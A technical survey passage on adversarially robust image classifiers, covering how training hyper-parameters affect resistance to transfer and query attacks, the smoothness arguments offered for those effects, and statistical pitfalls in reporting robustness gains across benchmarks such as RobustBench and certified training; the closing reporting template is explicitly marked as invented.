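|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 44.5% | 14.6% | 42.2% | 16.1% |
| Adversarial prompt tuning | 58.6% | 27.4% | 30.1% | 11.0% |
| Chen's method | 60.0% | 27.5% | 39.0% | 15.7% |

During tuning, the robust loss on test images of the seen classes stayed stable while the loss on unseen classes rose. Unlike ordinary robust overfitting, this increase would not show up on a validation set drawn from the seen classes.

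To check whether a poor choice of settings caused the gap between seen and unseen classes, Chen and colleagues repeated the standard method with learning rates from 0.001 to 0.004 and with 50 to 200 epochs. The gap appeared every time, though its size varied, so tuning these two values within those ranges may reduce the problem but does not remove it. They did not test learning rates far below 0.001 or runs far shorter than 50 epochs.

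Chen's own method trains extra "decoy" prompts to pick up features that work only on the seen classes, and pushes the main prompt away from them. A further penalty keeps the main prompt close to the hand-written one. Removing that penalty caused the largest drop in robust accuracy on unseen classes, from 15.7% to 12.5%. Even the full method stays slightly below the hand-written prompt on unseen classes, so its benefit there is mostly to limit the harm from tuning the prompt. An attack designed for the method lowered its robust accuracy on seen classes from 27.5% to 23.6%, which again shows that standard PGD can overestimate the robustness gained from a new loss. When a model will face new classes, a practical step in tuning is to hold out some classes as well as some images.

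Extending any of these results to language models would require new experiments. An attacker of a language model typically chooses discrete words instead of shifting pixel values by up to ε, and Ngnawé and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning on text has the same delay.

### What to re-tune first

The table lists settings in the order to re-tune them, ending with the one most likely to carry over unchanged. This order is a judgement based on the evidence above, as no study has compared different orders.

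| Setting | Evidence that it transfers | When and how to re-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Weak: the chosen rate fell from 0.3 to 0.1 as data grew, and fine-tuning has no standard value | After any change of dataset size, optimiser or starting weights |
| Increase in ε | Mixed: little effect on residual networks from scratch, decisive for non-robust backbones | Try T₂ before T₁; keep ε constant for a robust backbone |
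| Training length | Weak: it depends on the amount of fresh data | Follow robust validation accuracy, with held-out classes if new ones will appear |
| Weight decay | Good across widths on CIFAR-10, poor between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | On a new dataset, or with AdamW |
| Network size | A scaling law for wide residual networks on synthetic CIFAR-10 images only | When compute or image quality changes a lot |
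| Batch size | Moderate: 1,024 to 2,048 worked with millions of images | Together with the learning rate |
| Loss and weight averaging | Moderate: they matter less with synthetic data | When data is scarce, or clean accuracy has a fixed minimum |
| Attack steps and step size | Ten steps of 2/255 worked from 6 to 316 million parameters, without a comparison | When ε changes, scale the step size with it |

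## Settings that help against one kind of attacker and hurt against another

Most of the attacks described so far assume that the attacker can read the network's weights. Many companies keep their weights secret, which leaves an attacker two main methods. A transfer attacker trains a substitute network, uses its weights to create images that fool it, and sends those images to the target, hoping they fool it too. A query attacker sends the target many altered versions of one image and uses the target's answers to choose the next alteration.

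*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Pascal Zimmer and Ghassan Karame, preprint November 2025, AAAI 2026) measures how ordinary training settings affect resistance to transfer attacks and query attacks. Its main finding is that a lower learning rate helps against transfer attacks but hurts against query attacks. The networks were not trained on adversarial examples, so the results do not carry over directly to adversarial training.

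### One network, four hyper-parameters

The base case was a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, trained with SGD for up to 200 epochs with early stopping. The defaults were a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, a momentum of 0.9 and a batch size of 128. Zimmer and Karame changed one value at a time and averaged three runs.

Both attackers had a perturbation budget of 8/255 and attacked 1,000 test images. The transfer attacker used the Common Weakness attack, which looks for perturbations that work on several substitute networks at once. The substitutes were ten networks of various architectures trained with default settings. The query attacker used Square Attack with 500 queries per image.

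| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Under transfer | Under queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.004 | 92% | 5% | 21% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 0% | 26% |

Models resist transfer attacks only when trained at very low learning rates. Accuracy under transfer attacks is 1% at a tenth of the default rate and 48% at a thousandth, but the lower rate also reduces clean accuracy by 12 points and halves accuracy under query attacks. The trade-off is worse on ImageNet, where lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.002 raised accuracy under transfer attacks from 11% to 21% but reduced accuracy under query attacks from 34% to 23% and clean accuracy from 69% to 56%.

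These are results for the other three hyper-parameters, again for a single network on CIFAR-10:

| Changed value | Clean accuracy | Under transfer | Under queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 87% | 41% | 26% |
| Weight decay 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 94% | 1% | 34% |
| Weight decay 10⁻² | 79% | 11% | 16% |
| Momentum 0.8 | 95% | 0% | 28% |
| Momentum 0.99 | 84% | 4% | 17% |
| Batch size 32 | 94% | 0% | 36% |
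| Batch size 1,024 | 93% | 12% | 36% |
| Batch size 2,048 | 91% | 27% | 28% |

Zimmer and Karame recommend lower momentum against both transfer and query-based attacks. They recommend lower weight decay and larger batches against transfer attacks, and the reverse against query-based attacks. For a single network, the advice on transfer attacks holds for batch size. It holds unevenly for weight decay, with accuracy of 27% and 18% at the values on either side of 4 × 10⁻⁶. Momentum made no difference between 0.8 and 0.95.

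The claim about query attacks is much less certain. All four sweeps include the default setting, but the extended version reports its accuracy under these attacks as 26%, 28%, 29% and 34%, so differences of less than about eight points mean little. The larger drops may have occurred because some networks were poorly trained, rather than because of the attacker's method. Every single network with a clean accuracy of 85% or less kept at most 17% under query attacks, and every one with 87% or more kept at least 20%. The network trained with a weight decay of 10⁻² is in the first group, although by Zimmer and Karame's account that setting should have helped.

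### Several networks on separate data

Zimmer and Karame also averaged the class scores of three, five or seven networks. At the default learning rate, seven networks each trained on the full dataset still had 0% accuracy under transfer attacks and 40% under query attacks. Seven networks each trained on a separate share of the data had 63% accuracy under transfer attacks, 41% under query attacks and 86% on clean inputs. Lowering their learning rate to 0.001 raised accuracy under transfer attacks by only four points and reduced clean accuracy by 12 points. Splitting the data therefore provided most of the robustness to transfer attacks that a single network gains from a low learning rate.

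The abstract's gains of "up to 64%" against transfer attacks and 28% against query-based attacks are in percentage points, and both come from three networks on separate data. The 64-point gain is the difference between a learning rate of 0.001 and rates of 0.2 and above. Compared with the default rate, the gain is 59 points.

Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2024), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks*, had already found gains of up to 41 points under the same transfer attack by giving each network its own data, architecture, optimiser and schedule.

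### How the settings affect smoothness

Zimmer and Karame use the smoothness of the loss to explain the results, meaning how slowly its gradient changes as the input changes. They measure smoothness by the strongest curvature in any direction, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. A smaller value means a smoother loss.

Near a minimum with curvature h, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the weights' distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. The steps converge only if h is below 2/η, which is 20 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 20,000 at 0.0001. Training can therefore settle in sharper minima at a low learning rate than at a high one. The 2/η limit is exact for a quadratic loss. Real networks have been observed to follow it closely when each step uses the whole dataset and more roughly with small batches. A larger batch acts like a lower learning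 rate, because sharpness depends roughly on the ratio of learning rate to batch size. Weight decay acts through its product with the learning rate, and earlier work connects this product to how strongly the network's output responds to its input.

The next step in the argument connects the weights to the images, since an attacker changes only the images. Zimmer and Karame measured curvature with respect to the input on 100 images and found that it rose as the learning rate fell. This is a correlation, and although theoretical work on simpler cases makes the connection plausible, no proof covers these networks.

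### Why a less smooth target might resist transfer

Andreina and colleagues give a first-order formula for how much a transferred perturbation raises the target's loss, when the Euclidean norm limits the perturbation:

$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x L_{\text{target}}\rVert\,\cos\big(\nabla_x L_{\text{substitute}},\,\nabla_x L_{\text{target}}\big)$$

If the cosine is 0.25, the perturbation does a quarter of the damage of one computed on the target itself, and if the cosine is zero, it does none. When Zimmer and Karame kept a substitute's learning rate at 0.1 and lowered the target's, the median cosine fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero. This drop is their best evidence for the mechanism.

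The formula also contains the size of the target's gradient, which has the opposite effect. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) found that targets with small input gradients, for instance after stronger regularisation, resist transfer better. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) also found that examples transfer better when the target's gradient on them is larger. A less smooth network often has larger gradients, so the mismatch in direction must have outweighed this in Zimmer and Karame's experiments. They cite Demontis and colleagues in support, but in that work a smooth substitute, rather than a smooth target, helps the attacker, because an attack on it is less likely to get stuck in an irregularity that the target does not share.

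Zimmer and Karame also present the claim as a proposition, using an upper bound on the probability of transfer from *TRS* (2021), a paper on training diverse ensembles. Their version has one term for each network. The target's term is

$$\frac{\xi}{L_{\min}-\varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right)-\sigma\varepsilon^2}$$

where ξ is the target's average loss on clean images, L_min the smallest loss it gives to a wrong label, B the largest size of its gradient, S the highest cosine on any image and σ the curvature. A less smooth target has a larger σ, which makes the denominator smaller and the bound higher. *TRS* accordingly recommends smoother networks. The proposition states the opposite, that the bound falls as the target becomes less smooth, and this can be true only if S falls far enough to compensate.

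Lowering S from 0.25 to zero increases the denominator by only 0.08εB, so a larger rise in σε² cancels the benefit. Zimmer and Karame also measured the median cosine, while the bound uses the maximum. The bound may hold, but the proposition does not follow from it. Even a lower upper bound would not show that fewer examples transfer. The case for less smooth targets therefore rests on experiments.

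### Why a smoother target should resist queries

For queries, Zimmer and Karame use a known lower bound on the size of any perturbation δ that fools the network:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert \ \ge\ \frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert}-2\sigma\frac{c^2}{\lVert g\rVert^3}$$

Here g is the gradient at the clean image and c is how much the loss must rise before the prediction changes. With c = 1 and a gradient of size 2, the attacker needs a perturbation of at least 0.375 if the curvature σ is 0.5, but this guaranteed minimum falls to 0.25 if σ is 1.

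This step is proved, but the inequality does not include the number of queries. It limits every attacker, including one who can read the weights. It is a reasonable guess that a more distant adversarial example also takes more queries to find. Zimmer and Karame's argument is about attacks that estimate the gradient, and Square Attack uses no gradients.

### A search for settings that resist both

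Zimmer and Karame then searched all four hyper-parameters together with the genetic algorithm NSGA-II. It ran five generations of 20 settings for each arrangement of networks, maximising clean accuracy and the lower of the two robust accuracies. The table shows the settings they selected, with clean accuracy allowed to fall at most five percentage points below the single-network baseline of 92%. The last row is derived from the differences they report.

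| Networks | Clean accuracy | Under transfer | Under queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, average over the earlier sweeps | 92% | 8% | 28% |
| One, tuned | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Seven on the full data, tuned | 90% | 47% | 46% |
| Five on separate shares, tuned | 87% | 62% | 44% |
| Three on separate shares with uneven classes, tuned | 90% | 51% | 47% |
| One, adversarially trained | 86% | 69% | 68% |

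Among the tuned networks, the three on uneven shares have the best trade-off, at 47% against the stronger attacker. For one network, the search gained 43 points against transfer attacks but made no measurable gain against query attacks, where the two-point difference is well within the noise.

The best single-network setting combined a learning rate of 0.13, which is not low, with a batch size of 1,024 and a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Its ratio of learning rate to batch size is about a sixth of the default, which fits the idea that this ratio matters. The best weight decay varied from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻³ across arrangements, so none of these settings is a safe default for another system.

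The adversarially trained network was 7 to 22 points more robust to transfer attacks and 21 to 38 points more robust to query attacks, but its clean accuracy was one to four points lower. Zimmer and Karame note that adversarial training took up to 40 GPU hours, while their tuned networks needed only 41 epochs on average. This comparison leaves out the hyper-parameter search. By the operation count used earlier, a hundred ordinary runs of 41 epochs take about as much compute as four 110-epoch runs of PGD-AT, and an ensemble multiplies the number of networks to train. Tuning therefore saves compute only for someone who can reuse a setting without searching again.

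### Stronger attackers

The main weakness of the transfer test is its choice of substitutes. Andreina and colleagues say the usual transfer attacker knows the target's architecture, data and hyper-parameters, but *Tuning for Two Adversaries* changed the target's settings and kept the substitutes at the defaults. The appendix of the extended version does not test substitutes matched to the target, and its measurements of gradient similarity also use a substitute with the default learning rate. Part of the resistance at 0.0001 may therefore come from the target being trained differently from the substitutes, and an attacker who copied the setting would remove that advantage.

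Matched substitutes might not fully restore the attack, since examples from less smooth substitutes tend to transfer poorly. But an attacker can tune the substitute too. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020), examples transferred best from substitutes stopped well before the end of training, at every learning rate and batch size tried. Zimmer and Karame do not report testing such substitutes against their low-rate targets.

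The query test is also mild. AutoAttack allows Square Attack ten times as many queries, and more queries can only lower the measured accuracy. An attacker can also try both methods on the same image and needs only one to succeed. The tuned single network has 51% accuracy against the transfer attack and 30% against the query attack. Its accuracy against an attacker who uses both is therefore at most about 30%, and could be far lower if the two attacks fail on different images.

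The appendix also does not test an attacker who can read the weights. This attacker computes the gradient on the target network, so the cosine in the transfer formula is 1 and a mismatch between networks gives no protection. High accuracy under transfer attacks may mean only that the substitute's gradients point in the wrong direction, much as in gradient masking, while adversarial examples remain just as close to the clean images. By the curvature inequality, a less smooth network may even have adversarial examples that are closer to the clean images.

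*TRS* shows how much the two kinds of robustness can differ. It trained ensembles on CIFAR-10 with a penalty that made the members' gradients dissimilar, and their accuracy was 0.0% under a 50-step white-box PGD attack with a budget of 0.01, less than a third of 8/255. Adding a penalty that encouraged smoothness raised accuracy to 50.5%. Dissimilar gradients did not protect the ensembles without smoothness, which a very low learning rate reduces.

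If someone cannot run adversarial training and expects only transfer attacks, a larger batch is worth trying before a very low learning rate. A batch size of 2,048 gave 27% accuracy under transfer attack and lowered clean accuracy by four points. No evidence yet shows that the same trade-off exists for adversarially trained networks, and lowering weight decay to resist transfer attacks could reduce their white-box robustness by several points, as Pang's results show.

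## Reporting a gain without overstating it

Papers on adversarial training usually make their case with a table in which a new method scores higher than an old one. The settings behind the two rows can decide which method comes out ahead. Pang and colleagues trained WRN-34-10 with PGD-AT and with TRADES at two weight decays, and tested the networks with AutoAttack at 8/255. Batch normalisation was in train mode throughout. Their figures allow three different comparisons:

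| Weight decay, PGD-AT | Weight decay, TRADES | PGD-AT | TRADES | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 48.72% | 50.94% | TRADES by 2.22 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 52.19% | 50.94% | PGD-AT by 1.25 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 52.19% | 53.83% | TRADES by 1.64 |

The middle row shows a realistic mistake, since anyone who ran the original TRADES code and Rice's PGD-AT code as released would have mixed the weight decays this way. The order also changes on the network twice as wide, where PGD-AT leads by 2.1 points with mixed weight decays and TRADES leads by 1.0 when both use 5 × 10⁻⁴.

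Even the fair comparison needs to include clean accuracy. In the last row, TRADES is 1.6 points more accurate than PGD-AT under attack, but its clean accuracy is lower, at 84.0% compared with 86.1%.

### Chance differences between two networks

A test set is a sample of all the images the network might meet, so the measured accuracy differs by chance from the true one. For n images and a true accuracy p, the standard error is

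$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 0.5 points for 10,000 images and 1.6 points for 1,000. If two networks were tested on separate sets of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies would be 0.7 points.

Researchers normally test both networks on the same images, which makes the comparison more precise because some images are hard for every network. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, measured the size of this effect for certified training, which trains networks so that a verification program can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. They trained six CIFAR-10 networks, each with a different method, and counted how many the program could certify on each test image at 8/255. It certified all six on 2,268 images and none on 5,206. If the networks failed independently, the expected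 counts would be 18 and 766. The full set of counts implies that the certification results for two of these networks differ on about 11% of the images on average, compared with 45% under independence.

McNemar's test uses only the images on which the networks disagree. If network A is right and B wrong on b images, and the reverse holds on c images, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

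and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be chance. Suppose A and B disagree on 1,120 of 10,000 images, with A right on 610 and B on 510. A leads by one point, and z is 100/33.5, or 3.0. Someone who ignored the pairing would divide the same one-point lead by a standard error of about 0.7 and get 1.5, which is inconclusive. The test needs the result for every image, so it helps if authors publish these along with the totals.

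A statistically significant difference can still be tiny. Mao and colleagues also ran two verification programs on the same network, which gave different results for 9 of 10,000 images at 8/255. If all nine differences had gone in the same direction, z would have been 3.0 for a difference of 0.09 percentage points.

### Variation between seeds

McNemar's test compares two particular networks. Comparing two training methods also requires accounting for the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the images, because retraining with another seed gives a different network and a different score.

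The attack's randomness has little effect on the result. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) ran AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four networks, and the standard deviation was at most 0.018 points. Retraining the network changes the result far more. In Pang's repeated runs, the standard deviation under AutoAttack was 0.1 to 0.24 points. Mao and colleagues trained each method with three seeds, and the standard deviation of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.09 to 0.68 points.

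Variation of this size can change a ranking. The main results in *CTBENCH* come from a single seed. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP came first of six methods with 35.41% certified accuracy, and STAPS came fifth with 35.11%. Averaged over three seeds, STAPS came first with 35.32% and MTL-IBP second with 35.23%. Five of the six averages lay within half a point of one another, so neither ranking is good evidence of which methods are better.

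With three seeds per method and a standard deviation of 0.24 points, two averages must differ by about 0.54 points before the difference is significant at the 95% level. Five seeds per method lower this to 0.35 points. More seeds don't reduce the sampling error from the images, because every seed uses the same test set, so a careful report includes both a test over images and a test over seeds.

### The best of twenty runs

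Tuning adds another source of error, because the best score is partly due to luck. If 20 settings are equally good and their scores are normally distributed, the best score averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The figure is 0.85 for three settings and 2.5 for 100.

If 20 settings are equally good and their scores on the test images have a standard deviation of 0.24 points, the best score will be on average 0.45 points too high, which is close to the gain from label smoothing on ResNet-18. The inflation is larger on a small validation set. If two networks disagree on 11% of 1,000 images, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.1 points, or about 0.75 points per network. The best of 20 equal settings would then have a validation score that is on average 1.4 points too high.

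This calculation assumes the worst case, in which all the settings are equally good. When one setting is several points better than the rest, it is chosen because it is better, so the inflation is small. In either case, a score on fresh images avoids this bias. A lucky seed may still have made the chosen network better than others trained with the same setting, so the final figure should come from networks trained with new seeds.

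### How reported gains become too large

When researchers choose settings on the test images, their published results include this selection bias. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the practice as seemingly common in certified training. They followed it in their main experiments to allow comparison with earlier work, and measured its effect by repeating the tuning on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images held out for validation. For every method, settings tuned on the validation images gave a worse trade-off between clean and certified accuracy on the test images than settings tuned on the test images themselves. If these networks trained on only the remaining four fifths of the data, the smaller training set explains part of the gap. Choosing only the checkpoint on test images has a smaller effect, adding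 just 0.2 points in Rice's experiment.

A second error is to tune the new method and leave the baseline at its published setting. Suppose a method's robust accuracy varies across settings with a standard deviation of 2 points, which is plausible given that weight decay alone has an effect of nearly six points. The best of 20 settings would then beat a single arbitrary one by 3.7 points on average, even if the two methods were identical. The improvement would be real, but it would come from the search. In a recent preprint on catastrophic overfitting, for example, Pan retuned only the new method for each dataset.

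Leaderboard comparisons can overstate a gain when the networks differ in several ways at once. An older copy of the RobustBench table on Nicholas Carlini's website lists adversarial weight perturbation at 60.0% robust accuracy, almost eight points above the 52.2% that Pang's PGD-AT reached. However, the listed network is a WRN-28-10 trained with extra images. Another entry with the same architecture and extra images, but without the weight perturbation, has 59.5%, so the comparable gain is about half a point.

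The perturbation budget can differ too. One entry in the same table used ε = 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. The best AutoAttack figure in Pang's TRADES experiments, 54.6%, also comes from a run with a budget of 0.031. The same setting at 8/255 gave 53.8%. A second pair of runs shows no such drop, so most of that difference may be noise, but readers cannot tell from a table that mixes the two budgets.

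Quoting only a PGD score hides any weakness that PGD fails to find, as with the milder training attack in Pang's study. The defence with a discontinuous output is a more extreme case. According to Croce and colleagues, its inventors reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but Square Attack with 30 restarts lowered it to 7.4%.

Dropped runs don't appear in a paper, so cases are hard to document. Two of Pan's four runs without resets collapsed. Leaving those two out would raise the average accuracy under AutoAttack from 29.1% to 50.7%.

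Reporting the best of several seeds has a similar effect. Mao and colleagues state that earlier papers on certified training did this with three seeds. The practice hides a collapse completely. Even without one, it raises the reported score by 0.85 standard deviations on average, or about half a point for the least stable method at 8/255.

### Certified training after re-tuning the old baselines

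The clearest evidence on unequal tuning comes from certified training, where two teams retuned the old baselines. The main baseline is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes the range of values that each layer can produce. For example, a tiny network might output 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so the ReLU gives a value between 0 and 2. The network's output must then also lie between 0 and 2, which proves that it is never negative. IBP training lowers the worst loss that such ranges allow.

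Mao and colleagues put IBP and its successors into one code base, corrected errors in how earlier programs handled batch normalisation, and tuned every method. The table compares the certified accuracy of IBP with that of the best of four later methods, first in the published results and then in Mao and colleagues' results.

| Data and budget | IBP, published | Best later method, published | Lead | IBP, re-tuned | Best later method, re-tuned | Lead |
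|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.95% | 98.39% | 0.44 | 98.26% | 98.52% | 0.26 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10% | 93.62% | 0.52 | 93.80% | 93.95% | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85% | 63.24% | 10.39 | 55.99% | 64.41% | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97% | 35.44% | 0.47 | 35.28% | 35.41% | 0.13 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87% | 26.09% | 8.22 | 19.82% | 27.73% | 7.91 |

At the larger budget on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, the later methods' lead over IBP shrank by about 70%, and what is left is within the noise. On MNIST at 0.3, the three-seed averages are 93.82% for IBP and 93.90% for the best later method, each with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The large leads at small budgets mostly remained, so the later methods are a real advance there.

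The corrected code accounts for some of the improvement in the baselines, and Mao and colleagues warn that its effect can't be cleanly separated from that of tuning. In the one example they give, IBP on MNIST at 0.3, the published settings gave 93.18% in the corrected code, against 93.10% in the literature. Tuning then raised the result to 93.80%, so it accounted for 0.62 of the 0.70 percentage points gained.

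Tuning for certified accuracy alone can also reduce clean accuracy. CROWN-IBP, another early method, gained 3.1 points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 in this benchmark but lost 3.9 points of clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared whole Pareto fronts. For each method on each benchmark, they ran three Bayesian searches of 100 trials over all plausible hyper-parameter values, including those that earlier work had ruled out. Fifty trials per search often approximated the fronts well, but the fronts kept improving up to 100 trials.

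With this effort, CROWN-IBP at 2/255 gained nearly 6 points of clean accuracy over the best published results. At 8/255, the two early methods gave the best certified accuracy among networks with high clean accuracy, and the later methods did better where certified accuracy mattered more. The differences were modest across this whole trade-off. A hyper-parameter from the original IBP partly explains the results. Training begins with most of the weight on the clean loss and gradually shifts it to the certified loss. Later researchers dropped this shift because they considered it unnecessary, but Kaulen and colleagues found it crucial for the best trade-offs.

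Later methods still did better in some settings when all methods were tuned equally. At the small budgets on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, only later methods reached the combined front. On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP improved on its published clean and certified accuracy by about 2 points each, so it had also been undertuned in its original paper.

These changes may not be the same size in adversarial training, for which there seems to be no comparable study with equal search budgets. The shared setting in Pan and Yao's benchmark removes many accidental differences, but it favours whichever method it happens to suit. Equal effort means running the same number of trials of the same length for each method and including the baseline's important hyper-parameters in the search. For PGD-AT, those include weight decay and the training budget.

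### What RobustBench controls

RobustBench standardises the test. Croce and colleagues fix the budget at 8/255 for the ℓ∞ tables on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and at 4/255 for ImageNet, where they use a fixed set of 5,000 images. They run AutoAttack on the submitted networks themselves instead of copying the published scores. A new entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained weights, and the network has to meet three conditions:

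- Its gradients with respect to the input are not generally zero.
- It gives the same output every time for the same input.
- It does not run an optimisation procedure while classifying.

Defences that break these conditions often make standard attacks fail without making the network much more robust. If Square Attack lowers the accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result, the software prints a warning and the table marks the entry as potentially unreliable. If anyone finds a stronger attack, the table lists the lower figure in a separate column for the best known robust accuracy.

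RobustBench's rules largely leave out training. They don't limit the architecture, the compute or the number of tuning trials, and they don't require researchers to report how many seeds they ran or which images they used to choose the checkpoint. The table marks the use of extra data but doesn't count synthetic images as extra. In April 2026, the first network in the CIFAR-10 table had used 300 million synthetic images, which a footnote mentioned, but the column for extra data was unticked. Others can use a network's weights to repeat the test, but repeating the training is a separate problem, as the 3.7-point shortfall of Debenedetti's team showed.

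That first entry was still the largest network of Bartoldson and colleagues from 2024, with 73.71%. The second was MeanSparse, a method that modifies a finished network, here the same one by Bartoldson and colleagues. The modified network scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, an apparent gain of 1.6 points. An attack that replaces the gradient of the added component lowers it to 73.10%, which is 0.6 points below the unmodified network. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, where the table of RobustBench gives these figures:

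| Data | Original network, best known | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In both cases, the whole gain disappears under an adaptive attack. The small remaining deficits don't prove that MeanSparse lowers robustness, because the two networks faced different sets of attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) nevertheless lists MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 network, at 75.28%. Anyone who cites the leaderboard should take the figure from the "best known" column.

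The leaderboard also seems to have few recent entries. Bunzel counts 98 networks in the CIFAR-10 table for 8/255, and the newest are from 2024. The news list that Croce and colleagues keep on the project's package page starts with an item from May 2022. A method that beats every entry has therefore beaten the best of 2024, and claiming the current record requires a separate literature search.

RobustBench lists clean accuracy but not what the same architecture achieves with ordinary training. Bunzel tried to supply this comparison and found that, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust networks are on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of matching architecture. But more than half of the matches are only approximate. For instance, the large WRN-70-16 is compared with the published result of a much smaller network. The ordinary networks also come from other papers,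 which used different training data. Training one ordinary network with the same architecture and data gives a better reference, and it takes far less compute than a PGD-AT run.

### A reporting template

The template below describes an invented method that adds a penalty to PGD-AT, and its accuracies are also invented. The compute is based on Pan and Yao's training speed for ResNet-18 and assumes the penalty makes each run about 10% slower.

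| Item | New method | Baseline (PGD-AT) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | White-box, ℓ∞, test budget 8/255 on CIFAR-10 | Same |
| Network and data | ResNet-18, 45,000 training images, no extra or synthetic images | Same |
| Attack for the final score | AutoAttack, standard version, all 10,000 test images; an adaptive attack on the penalty lowers accuracy by a further 0.1 points | AutoAttack, standard version, all 10,000 test images |
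| Search space | Weight decay 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³, learning rate 0.05 to 0.2, label smoothing 0 to 0.2, penalty weight 0.1 to 10 | Same, with a training budget of 8/255 to 9.6/255 in place of the penalty weight |
| Trials | 24 random settings, 110 epochs each | Same |
| Selection data | 5,000 held-out training images; PGD-10 for settings and checkpoints, AutoAttack for three finalists | Same |
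| Seeds | Five new ones, none collapsed, none left out | Same |
| Robust accuracy per seed | 49.4, 49.1, 49.6, 49.2, 49.5% | 48.7, 48.4, 48.9, 48.6, 48.5% |
| Best checkpoint, average | 49.4% (standard deviation 0.2) | 48.6% (0.2) |
| Last checkpoint, average | 48.1% (0.3) | 46.9% (0.3) |
| Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | 82.1% | 82.5%; ordinary training gives 94.8% |
| Training compute | 24 trials and 5 final runs of 2.3 GPU hours: 67 hours | 24 trials and 5 final runs of 2.1 GPU hours: 61 hours |
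| Testing compute | 8 GPU hours | 8 GPU hours |

"Best checkpoint" here means the one with the highest robust accuracy on the held-out images.

Before rounding, the averages differ by 0.74 points, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 1.03 points based on the variation between seeds. The paired test compares the two methods' median networks, which have robust accuracies of 49.4% (new method) and 48.6% (baseline). If only the new method's network is robust on 600 images and only the baseline's on 520, z is 2.4, so the lead is also unlikely to be due to the choice of test images.

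A fair summary is that, with equal tuning, the penalty raises a ResNet-18's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 0.7 points and lowers its clean accuracy by 0.4 points. An author could report a gain of 2.7 points from the same runs by comparing the new method's best seed, at 49.6%, with the baseline's last checkpoint, at 46.9%.
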